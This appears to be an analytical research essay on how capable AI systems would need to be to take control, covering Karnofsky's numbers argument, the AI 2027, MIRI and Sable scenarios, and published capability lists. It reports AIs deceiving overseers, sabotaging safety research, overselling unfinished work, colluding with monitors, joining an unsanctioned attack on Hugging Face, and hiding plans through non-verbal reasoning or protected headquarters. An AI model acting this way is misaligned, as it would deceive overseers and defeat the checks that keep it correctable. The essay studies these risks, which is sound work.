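For this Epoch AI estimate, researchers first calculated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). People think at about 380 words a minute, so that output would match the daily thinking of 80 million workers. On software tasks, however, GPT-5 needed far more tokens than a person to do the same work. By that measure, the output matched the work of only 2.4 million to 24 million people. The researchers combined the two methods.

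Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run one copy gives a smaller number of copies. OpenAI's hardware for running models could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough for 1.2 million copies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s. If all of them ran Karnofsky's AI as efficiently as OpenAI runs its models, there would be about 39 million copies.

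Other estimates use different shortcuts. Milkweed's *Compute as People* assumes that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour. The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) works from what customers pay for AI. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts fewer but much faster copies at the end of 2027.

| Estimate | Hardware | Copies or equivalent workers |
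|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's example, around 2036 | What trained the first human-level AI | 300 million |
| His running cost, autumn 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 1.2 million |
| His running cost, end of 2025 | All AI chips in operation | 39 million |
| Denain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million |
| Milkweed, end of 2024 | All AI chips | 8 million at most |
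| 01.me, early 2026 | What current AI revenue pays for | 6.8 million |
| AI 2027, end of 2027 | 6% of a leading company's computing | 1 million, at 50 times human thinking speed |

These numbers aren't directly comparable, since some are based on tasks AI can do today and others on an AI that doesn't exist yet. Still, no central estimate for 2024 to 2026 comes close to 300 million. The gap could close quickly, because the world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025. Two more years of growth at that rate would be enough to run 300 million copies, using Karnofsky's figure for the computing each copy needs, although many companies would own the chips.

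Companies report running far fewer agents together. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, about a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's population. That count leaves out the copies working for customers, but it is the best available indication of how many agents one company already runs on its own projects.

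### Somewhere safe from shutdown

In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies create most of the AI population because AI is profitable, and they gradually let the systems make business decisions and operate robots and military drones. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to win together, much as revolutionaries avoid small, hopeless uprisings.

If people discovered the plan too early, they could attack or switch off the few areas where most of the servers are. So Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a place they control and can safely expand. Human allies might own it for them, or a government might protect it in return for help. The AIs might also hide their activity on a company's own servers. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and supporters, outsiders might hesitate to attack it, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

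Rivalry between governments could help the AIs get a place where they are hard to shut down. A country that feared an attack on its AI projects might move them to fortified sites with their own power supplies and staff them with people who distrust outsiders. Foreigners would then find it hard to shut the AIs down. But the country's own officials would still be inside with access to the switches, so the AIs would have to win them over or get around them.

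Keeping the number of AIs small might not solve the problem. Karnofsky quotes Shulman's description of a world with plenty of unused computing power as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped could fill rented servers with copies of itself and face little competition for them. Karnofsky assumes that computer security is poor enough for a reasonably competent attacker to get through. His argument also requires large amounts of computing to be easy to rent, which seems less likely in a world that had deliberately restricted human-level AI. A government that imposed that restriction would have good reason to check who was renting servers.

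### What counts as human-level?

Karnofsky says each of the AIs he describes might have the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and financial traders. Hardly anyone is good at all three jobs, so a system that is good at all of them would have superhuman breadth even if it didn't beat the specialists at anything.

Current systems don't have that breadth, and running more copies of a system doesn't remove a weakness that all the copies share. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on METR's tests. But Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that no measured part of Anthropic's AI research was fully autonomous by August 2026.

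It would also be hard to find useful work for so many copies at once. A manager with a million new employees would have to decide what each should do, in what order, and who should check the results. A thousand analysts are harder to organise than a million drones watching a city, because the analysts' work has to fit together. New products also take time to build, test and sell, however many copies work on them. So the copies might not make the company rich in their first year, though investors might lend against inventions that looked promising.

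None of this refutes Karnofsky's conclusion, because a takeover might not need hundreds of millions of productive workers, and a smaller number in the right jobs could be more dangerous.

### Would they act together?

Copies of one AI have the same training, so they should be good at predicting one another, but they may not want the same thing. If each copy cares about completing its own task, two copies that need the same server will compete for it.

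AIs can cooperate well when people ask them to. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem and shared their findings in a common forum. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But the agents spent 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the humans. The result, which is Anthropic's own, is good evidence that several agents can work as a productive team, but it doesn't show that they are more skilled than people.

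There is now evidence that AI agents have cooperated without being asked to. In an August 2026 review, METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

That makes coordination among AIs much harder to dismiss as science fiction. But about 500 agents didn't take part, the attack came out of a test rather than an attempt to gain lasting power, and people found out about it. The AIs Karnofsky describes would have to cooperate in far greater numbers, for months or years, without anyone learning enough to stop them.

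Large numbers make secrecy harder. Suppose each of N copies has a small, independent chance p per year of exposing the plan. The chance that it stays secret for a year is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If each of 300 million copies has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving the plan away within a year, the plan has a 74% chance of surviving the year. At one in 100 million, it has only a 5% chance. The copies' mistakes probably aren't independent, since they all share one design. If copies of that design almost never give the plan away, the number of copies might not matter much. But the similarity also helps defenders, because a trick that exposes one copy is likely to work on many others.

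### A balance of power

One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so the systems will keep each other in check. Karnofsky thinks this works against many stories about one dangerous AI, but not if AIs in general have different goals from humans and are willing to work together against them. In that case, the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

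The reply is correct but limited, because it assumes much of what is in dispute. People who expect a balance of power don't think AIs from different companies will all end up on the same side.

The distribution of hardware partly supports their view. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows OpenAI and Google DeepMind using almost the same amount. If copies of one company's model conspired, they would therefore be running on a minority of the hardware, and some of the rest would be running rival models that could help the defenders.

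That may change. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's AI computing and their share grew by a third every year, they would have about 80% within five years. AIs from separate companies might also have similar goals, and those with different goals could still agree to share power if they trusted one another to keep the agreement. A disagreement among them might give people time to react, although a war between AIs could be disastrous for humans.

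### Why people might not switch them off

People who rely on AI for most of their work will be reluctant to shut it down. They may also depend on automated systems to detect problems. At Anthropic, a monitor checks every action the agents take on the platform before it happens. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human, according to Mint. People could hardly read everything that 30,000 agents do. But if the monitors failed in the same way as the agents, or colluded with them, the humans might see nothing unusual.

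Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. In civil wars and revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success, and AIs might do the same. But humans can also change quickly once they see a threat, and they would have more reason to unite against hostile AIs than the two sides in a civil war have to unite with each other. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised tighter safeguards. So people do respond to warnings, but it's unclear whether they would give up systems their economy depended on.

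### Has the superhuman skill disappeared?

Karnofsky's first 300 million AI copies would not outnumber humans or do most of their work. To win at that size, the copies would need to be much better organised than their opponents. If all of them worked on the takeover and only 1% of working-age people actively resisted, the AIs would outnumber their opponents six to one. But if the copies had to spend 99% of their time on ordinary jobs to avoid suspicion, the same opponents would effectively outnumber them almost 17 to one.

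The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, according to Epoch AI. The AIs would have to run a secret organisation about 140 times as large, with few leaks or quarrels, and no human organisation has managed anything like that. Each copy might have only ordinary social skills, but the group would coordinate far better than humans can.

Speed could give the group another advantage. In the forecast for AI 2027, each copy thinks 50 times as fast as a human, so it could do a year of human thinking in about a week.

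So in the numbers model, the group has the superhuman ability rather than any individual, and it may come close to what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence. Karnofsky makes a plausible case that no single copy has to be superhuman at any skill, but he hasn't shown that AIs could take control without any superhuman ability, unless people had already given them so much power that they needed little organisation.

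The distinction matters for defence because people could weaken the group without making any copy less capable. They could limit how copies communicate, have different models check each other, and keep physical control of the servers.

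## What do takeover scenarios written since 2021 assume?

The AIs in takeover stories tend to be more capable than the plot needs. An AI that could outwit a government may win because a committee trusted it, and one that is superb at hacking may hardly need to hack. We can test whether a story depends on a high level of skill by lowering that skill to an adequate level and asking whether the ending would change.

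### Better than the best humans at something that matters

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) splits the case for worry into six premises. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build AIs that make plans, understand what gaining power would do for them, and have "advanced capability". He defines this as outperforming the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.

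Requiring superiority in only "some set" of tasks is much weaker than requiring it in everything, and Carlsmith says explicitly that these AIs need not beat humans in every strategically relevant field. A group of smaller systems can also qualify. But the AI must be able to automate the tasks in that set almost completely, which is still demanding. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested beat champion debaters in short text conversations, but such conversations are only a small part of what a political campaigner or a diplomat does.

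Carlsmith wanted a condition closer to necessary than to sufficient, so he set it low enough to include AIs that might not be very threatening even in large numbers. He doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient.

His probabilities show how much else has to go wrong. In 2021 he gave a 65% chance that such systems would become feasible by 2070, but only about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by the whole route. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

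0.05 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.08

so even if people could build these AIs, he thought the chance of catastrophe was about 8%. (A year later he raised the overall figure to more than 10%.) Much of the gap has nothing to do with skill, since the other premises also cover whether companies would want such AIs and whether the AIs would seek power.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why an AI that met his condition might lose. An AI that far outperforms the best individual might not beat the best organisations, which will have good technology and perhaps AIs that work for them. Its hacking would have to work against the defences that exist by then. He expects people to catch some early attempts, and a frightening one could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. The outcome then depends heavily on whether the AI can add to its abilities and resources before people correct the problem.

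A takeover doesn't have to leave a single AI in charge. Carlsmith thinks humans would be in a precarious position if nearly all the most capable AIs sought power and controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth. The AIs' role in the economy might then matter as much as any one skill.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes both Carlsmith's condition and a looser one, that some AIs will perform many important tasks at or above human level. An AI could meet the looser condition without beating the best humans at anything, and the important tasks might include translation or accounting, which bring little power. Meeting it is therefore not enough for an AI to take control, though it may be a reasonable place to start an argument about risk.

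### A small nation of scientists

MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to AI as an extinction threat, is about a much stronger AI. MIRI uses the simplest version of the uniform-superiority model, defining artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

But MIRI relies on much less than this to explain why the AI would win. It asks readers to imagine at least a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. In one week they would do about 192 years of thinking, which MIRI rounds to two hundred years of scientific progress. The AI would then defeat humanity for the same reason a 21st-century army would defeat an 11th-century one.

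MIRI calls this a minimum because it expects an AI to think better as well as faster. But the conclusion of the military comparison depends mainly on one skill, developing technology at enormous speed. It doesn't require the AI to think better, be good at business or be unusually charming. MIRI's explanation would work about as well if the AI were only adequate at everything else.

Experiments would slow this progress, as they would with nanotechnology. MIRI acknowledges this, but replies that a fast-thinking AI can work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. The AI could also save time by focusing on tiny machines or engineered microbes.

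The scientists would also have to keep their work secret. MIRI thinks that even fairly unintelligent people can lie low and act nice until they can seize power. People can hide an ambition that way, but a weapons programme is much harder to hide. MIRI adds that an AI could prepare many kinds of attack at once. Each would give people something else to discover, so this helps only if the AI is very good at concealment.

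### A six-to-four vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes its AIs' abilities month by month, so readers can check what the AIs can do at each turning point. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague story is more likely to be true, but the team chose a detailed one because it gives people specific claims to examine, even if the particular sequence is unlikely.

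Agent-1, the first major model in the story, knows more facts than any human but is bad at simple long tasks, such as finishing a video game it hasn't played before. By September 2027, its successor Agent-4 can replace a team of 200 top experts on month-long projects. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 60 times human speed. Agent-4 is also a superhuman hacker, so the company has put it in charge of cybersecurity.

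People still become suspicious of Agent-4. A weaker model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise is added to its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and takeover. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it.

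The story then splits in two. In one version, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and humanity loses control. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down. Staff cut off the copies' shared memory, question isolated copies about their past research, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down.

Agent-4 has the same skills in both versions. Its superhuman research and hacking skills get it to the vote with a good chance of survival, but they don't decide the result. The argument for continuing is largely that a Chinese company is only two months behind. With a longer lead, the same evidence might have persuaded one more member.

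If the committee lets it continue, Agent-4 designs Agent-5. One copy of Agent-5 is twice as far beyond the best human genius at AI research as that genius is beyond a typical scientist at the company. It is also better at office politics than any group of humans. But Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that winning the committee's trust isn't especially difficult, because the members have already decided things are probably fine. A competent lobbyist might have managed that step. Agent-5 needs more skill later, when it becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials and talks the military into removing humans from its chain of decisions.

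Hacking plays a limited part in the takeover. AI 2027 argues that an AI in this position probably wouldn't escape from its data centre, because the harm from being discovered would outweigh the benefit of being free. Agent-4 may do some hacking to conceal its research. Agent-5 could show its overseers fake code but doesn't take the risk, because they can't understand the real code.

Agent-5 also has little physical power when it takes control. Humans could probably still shut it down in December 2027, but in the story that month is probably their last plausible chance to control their future. In 2028, Agent-5 directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year. Agent-5's successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons only in 2030, when people already know they couldn't win a fight.

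The biological weapons are essential to the extinction but not to the loss of control. The outcome depends more on a smaller event in 2028, when a Chinese AI that is only "mildly superhuman" realises what Agent-5 is doing and the two agree to support each other against humans. If the Chinese AI had warned Beijing instead, Agent-5 would have faced a government that knew about the plan and had nuclear weapons.

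### The assumptions side by side

The table lists Agent-4 and Agent-5 separately because Agent-4 can still lose. For Carlsmith, "optional" means that a skill can count towards his condition, but he doesn't require that particular one.

| | Carlsmith | MIRI | Agent-4, October 2027 | Agent-5, December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Optional | At least that of brilliant scientists at 10,000 times human speed | Equal to 200 top experts on month-long projects | One copy far beyond the best human at AI research |
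| Hacking | Optional | Far above human | Superhuman | Could attack China without leaving a trace |
| Persuasion | Optional | Far above human | Very high in leaked test results | Better than any group of humans at office politics |
| Strategy | Optional | Far above human | Hides its aims, but people suspect it | Might win a coup now, but prefers to wait |
| Physical production | Not on his list, though automated factories would help | Far above human, probably starting with tiny machines or microbes | None of its own | Very little, since people still do the work |
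| Comparison group | Best individuals | Civilization | Teams of experts | Groups of experts and officials |
| What decides the outcome | Whether it gains strength faster than people can correct it | New technology | A committee's vote | Officials' trust, then a deal with a rival AI |

These AIs get physical production in different ways. MIRI's AI invents the machines it needs, while Agent-5 persuades investors and governments to pay for factories and workers to build them. Carlsmith points out that by the time such AIs exist, businesses may already have automated much of the world's infrastructure. An AI's production skill might therefore matter less than who owns the machines and whether the owners let the AI run them.

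### Sable, with and without the extras

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable. SuperSummary's study guide describes Sable as an advanced reasoning model that a company called Galvanic trains in the near future. Galvanic sets it to work on a large collection of maths problems, and the story eventually leads to a global pandemic.

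AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how its 40-minute video adapts the story. The video simplifies or drops some parts of the plot, such as the maths problems and the several waves of the pandemic. It also makes Sable more like current AI systems, because Yudkowsky and Soares had given it abilities that the leading models lacked. In the book, for example, Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of words.

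The video is a rough test of which details the ending depends on. If Sable can still win without a detail the makers removed, the ending probably doesn't depend on that detail. The test is rough because a scriptwriter can skip difficulties that a real AI would have to solve.

Reasoning in numbers hides an AI's plans from anyone who tries to read its thoughts, though it doesn't help the AI win a fight. An AI that reasons in words has to hide its plans some other way or hope that nobody looks. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the company builds a new model, Safer-1, that thinks in English. Safer-1 still has goals its makers didn't intend, and it can already make AI research 20 times as fast, but it can't plot much because people would read its plans in its reasoning.

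Making a takeover story more realistic in one respect can make it less realistic in another. If Sable thought in words, its abilities would be closer to those of real systems, but the people at Galvanic would have to be more careless for the takeover to succeed.

### Getting out is not winning

Many stories spend a long time on how the AI escapes. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* treats escape and takeover as separate problems. Even if a completely reckless company made escape easy, the AI would still have to out-compete humans, and Redwood thinks only a very capable AI could do that.

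Redwood also offers some rough guesses about the danger if a company makes no special effort to deal with hidden bad intentions. It compares the total risk with a given chance of AI takeover:

- AIs that make AI research three times as fast pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover.
- At ten times as fast, it is about as bad as a 5% chance.
- When AIs can just fully automate AI research, it is about as bad as a 25% chance.

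The guesses rise twentyfold from the first level to the second. Redwood calls them very uncertain. The increase doesn't show how much harder the second AI would be to stop, because part of it comes from people giving better AIs more freedom, and part from a greater chance that such AIs will secretly work against their makers.

Redwood measures all this with a single skill, the ability to speed up AI research. That makes sense if an AI's other skills tend to improve along with it. But an AI that was superb at research and hopeless at politics would get the same risk estimate as one superb at both, although the second would presumably be much more dangerous after an escape.

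Redwood's point about out-competing humans is most convincing for an AI that breaks out and then has to fight for resources. Agent-5 never breaks out, and people keep giving it more power. It therefore has to be useful and avoid suspicion, but it doesn't have to beat everyone at once. By the time an open contest is possible, it has most of the advantages.

### How long will uneven profiles last?

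MIRI expects weak AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong AIs to be far outside the human range. It finds the idea of "human-level" AI misleading because AIs don't usually stay near the human level for long. Within a year, Go AIs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch, without studying human games, and far surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI thinks it would be very strange if this pattern held for everything AI already does well but not for science and engineering.

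If MIRI is right, an uneven but dangerous AI wouldn't stay uneven for long. Suppose every skill takes the same time, d, to go from adequate to far above human. An AI can't meet the threshold-plus-spike condition until its last needed skill becomes adequate, and it meets the uniform-superiority condition d after that. It therefore meets only the weaker condition for at most d.

Suppose, using invented dates, that an AI becomes adequate at hacking in 2027 and at running factories in 2035, and that each skill takes one year to go from adequate to far above human. Its skills would be uneven for about eight years, but it could meet the weaker condition without the stronger one for only one year, from 2035 to 2036, when it was far above human at hacking and adequate at running factories. Before that, it couldn't run the factories its plan needed.

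The result is very different if skills improve at different speeds. An AI can play Go against itself millions of times and always learn who won, but an AI that runs mines or negotiates treaties gets slower and less clear feedback. If AI took ten years to go from adequate to far above human at factory management, the uneven period could last until 2045. AI Impacts' evidence that the human range is wide also suggests that AI may take a while to cross it in some skills.

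An AI that can use human labour also doesn't have to wait until 2035. If people run its factories, as they do at first in *AI 2027*, it can start its plan once its other skills are good enough. Even if MIRI is right that each skill improves quickly, the uneven period could still last for years.

Recent AIs are uneven. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. He relies mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are no longer Anthropic's best models. In April 2026 he gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, but he thought it very likely to persist on work where even human experts often disagree.

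A takeover plan would include a lot of work like that, since the AI can't test the plan in the real world first. In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that the same sloppiness would ruin any complex plan. He compared the AIs to Elizabeth Holmes, who deceived people about her blood-testing company for years but never had a working product.

The reply was that AIs might be able to run all the research and manufacturing for a robot army far stronger than the conventional forces of early 2026, while people still struggled to get good theoretical safety research out of them. It's easy to see whether a robot army works, but much harder to tell whether an argument about AI safety is correct. The first participant wasn't convinced, because equipping an army involves many purchasing decisions that are hard to check, especially if other AIs are trying to swindle the buyers.

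The AIs in the reply are supposed to be much more capable than humans in nearly every relevant way, so they aren't really an example of adequate skill plus one strong advantage. They might do poor safety research because nobody has managed to make them try. The reason for this weakness makes a big difference to how dangerous they are. An AI that can't do careful work on hard-to-check problems will have the same trouble in a takeover, but one that has merely learned to make such work look good may do much better when it wants the result itself.

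Current failures may involve both causes. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that when someone asks the AI directly whether it followed all the instructions, it typically admits at once that it didn't, so it may have been able to tell that the work was incomplete. But AIs that review other AIs' work sometimes believe flattering reports even after being told exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

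That second weakness would be a serious problem for a large group of AIs trying to take control, because each would have to rely on what the others told it. Companies have good commercial reasons to fix the obvious cases, but Greenblatt is somewhat sceptical that those reasons alone will lead them to fix the cases that are hardest to measure.

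## Which skills must be at least adequate?

An AI's weakness in a skill can stop a takeover only if the plan requires that skill. Several research groups have published lists of the abilities an AI would need to escape human control or wipe people out. The lists differ in length, and some include things that aren't skills.

### RAND's four requirements

The strictest list of required skills comes from *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, May 2025). A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change.

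The team concluded that detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and spread out. It considered extinction by disease plausible but very difficult to bring about. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Some communities would also isolate themselves. Ordinary climate change wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable, but large releases of much more powerful greenhouse gases could.

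The team concluded from this work that extinction would require all four of the following: an objective of causing it, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade and conceal, and the ability to survive without people.

The objective is a motive, so skill can't replace it, but it may not be necessary. The team says none of its scenarios could happen by accident, which is plausible for the three threats it studied. In Bostrom's book, however, an AI that nobody can stop might kill people by building over the land they live on. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that catastrophic risk from AI doesn't require an explicit intention to harm humanity.

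The other three requirements have no stated level of skill. "Persuade humans to help" could mean getting one technician to follow instructions or getting a government to change its policy. The ability to carry on without people is just as vague. The team included it because causing full extinction would take further action after society began to collapse. An AI that didn't care about its own future would have to keep running only until that work was finished, which might be much easier than meeting Cotra's standard of making more copies of itself indefinitely.

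RAND's list is also about extinction, and taking control requires less. An AI that wants control doesn't need to aim to kill everyone or be able to survive without humans. It still needs some influence over physical systems, but it could get that through the people who operate them.

Taking control first would also make it easier for an AI to cause human extinction later. Conquerors usually win by convincing people that resistance is pointless rather than by killing everyone. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered. The bombing wasn't the only reason for the surrender, since a German army had already invaded. An AI that ruled humanity could have people build whatever it needed under a false pretext. It would no longer have to hide from anyone able to stop it, and it could spend centuries on the task.

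So RAND's four requirements apply to an AI that attacks a world still free to resist. They are a poor guide to the abilities an AI needs at the start if it plans to take control first. The study still shows that killing everyone is much harder than causing a disaster. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND thought an AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. Those conditions depend on what people do as well as on the AI's skill.

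### What an AI needs to escape control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a list that concerns loss of control instead of extinction. It describes seven capabilities:

- Agentic capabilities: acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, delegating tasks, using tools and reaching goals despite obstacles.
- Deception: systematically producing false beliefs in others.
- Theory of mind: working out what people believe and want, and how they reason.
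- Situational awareness: using information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is in a test.
- Oversight evasion: getting around monitoring systems or disabling them.
- Persuasion: convincing people to believe or do something.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation: creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself.

Bengio and colleagues call this a non-exhaustive selection of relevant capabilities, not a list of necessary ones. They don't specify how strong each capability must be, and they report that experts don't agree on which combination is required or at what level. They say that an AI would have to use several capabilities together, in sequence, over long periods and in the real world.

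The list covers only AIs that actively undermine human control. It leaves out cases where people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually give control away. In those cases, an AI might need few of the seven capabilities.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* counts an AI's deployment as a separate condition for losing control, which the 2025 edition didn't. This is a useful change because permission can make a skill unnecessary. For example, cloud companies check the identity of new customers, and AIs have had trouble getting past those checks, but an AI whose owner has already given it an account doesn't have to pass them.

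*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds hacking, AI research, and earning or seizing money and computing power to the list. It also includes agency, oversight evasion and persuasion.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) reports another list, from a group called AIRE. The list separates what an AI can do from what it tends to do. The capabilities are agency, deception, situational awareness, autonomous replication and adaptation, and AI research. The tendencies include power-seeking, lawlessness and exploiting loopholes in a task.

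*SysAdmin* shows why the separation matters. Azarm and colleagues gave seven AI models administrator access to an isolated computer system and asked them to do ordinary maintenance jobs. While setting up secure logins, for example, a model could also have given itself a permanent way back in. Across 2,800 tasks, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5%, depending on the model. These models could have taken more power than they needed, but rarely did. We can't tell from this result what they would do if they had a realistic chance of taking control.

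### What experts can't agree on

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for a list of skills that governments could act on. Their *Loss of Control Playbook* compares the 2025 safety report with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Both include deception, autonomous replication, AI research and situational awareness. The safety report also lists persuasion, hacking and theory of mind, while the EU code adds behaviours such as seeking power and resisting changes to the AI's goals.

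Stix and colleagues found no consensus on three points.

**Which capabilities are necessary.** The two documents overlap, but neither settles which of their entries an AI could do without.

Researchers have not settled what each capability consists of. They disagree, for example, about whether autonomous replication and adaptation could lead to a loss of control if the AI could not copy itself. Google DeepMind's researchers at first grouped deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its makers' goals, with other kinds of deception and persuasion, but later made it a separate research area with its own parts.

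AI companies set thresholds for when a capability becomes dangerous, but not for loss of control as such. One of Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind's was that AI had already made AI progress substantially faster than before. An AI could pass either threshold and still be unable to take over anything, or be dangerous in some other way without reaching either.

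Even if researchers settled all three points, they would still need to know how capabilities combine. Stix and colleagues note that companies usually set a separate threshold for each capability, so an AI could stay just below all of them and still be dangerous because of its combination of capabilities.

They also examined 40 published loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of which were concrete enough to place on a graph of severity and persistence. In eight of the 12, people could eventually contain the damage, though perhaps only after great losses. Only four were permanent and as severe as extinction. A list of what an AI needs to cause extinction therefore has little relevance to most of the scenarios people have described in detail.

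### How good is the evidence for each ability?

Uuk and colleagues took eight properties from published accounts of how a loss of control might happen, and asked how well experiments support the claim that AIs have each one. They made 25 assessments from 19 studies, because some studies tested more than one property.

For each assessment, three of the researchers separately judged whether the experiment measured the property it was supposed to measure, whether it covered all the important parts of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated each of these "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote.

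A single "insufficient" answer made the evidence "speculative". If most answers were cautious, the property was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what the study had found. If most were "reasonable", the evidence was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The researchers then combined the results for each property.

Six properties came out as weakly plausible: agency, persuasion, strategic deception, self-preservation, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training reward) and goal misgeneralization (learning a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere). Autonomous replication was speculative because two studies conflicted. One found evidence that models could replicate, though it didn't test the whole process under realistic conditions. The other tested the separate steps and found that models fell short.

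Situational awareness was rated weakly implausible, even though strategic deception was rated plausible. Uuk and colleagues say that to deceive its testers, an AI has to recognise when they are testing it, which takes some situational awareness. The two ratings don't necessarily conflict, because they grade the quality and direction of the evidence, not the AI's level of skill.

The rating also depends heavily on who judges. Uuk and colleagues estimated that ratings of situational awareness would range from highly implausible among stricter judges to weakly plausible among more lenient ones. Bengio and colleagues are more confident and say that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably in tests.

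The ratings are too old to be a good guide to what the best AIs can do now. They also don't show which properties a takeover requires. Citing published accounts, Uuk and colleagues describe all eight as necessary contributors, but that is doubtful for some of them. For example, a person could order an AI to undermine human control. An AI that did exactly as it was told would need neither a flaw in its reward nor a goal it had learned by mistake.

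### Where the lists agree

The table leaves out levels because none of the lists gives any. A dash means the ability has no entry of its own, though it may be part of another entry.

| Ability | RAND, for extinction | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | *The Singapore Consensus* | AIRE, as reported by Azarm and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving people or evading oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
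| Acting and planning autonomously | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Situational awareness | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous replication | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| AI research | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Hacking | – | In the text, but not the table | Yes | – | – |
| Theory of mind | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Getting money and computing power | – | – | Yes | – | – |
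| Controlling physical systems | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Carrying on without people | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Motives and tendencies | Included | Separate | Separate | Separate | Included |

Deception or oversight evasion is the only ability on all five lists. That is some evidence that it is important, but the lists aren't independent. *The Singapore Consensus* cites the international safety report for its list, and Uuk and colleagues used the same report to help find studies.

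The listed skills also depend on one another. According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), strategic deception requires situational awareness, goal-directed behaviour and theory of mind. An AI that is adequate at deception must therefore be adequate at all three, at least when dealing with the people it has to deceive. For the same reason, poor situational awareness could ruin several abilities at once, so the length of the list is a poor guide to how hard it would be for an AI to become adequate at everything on it.

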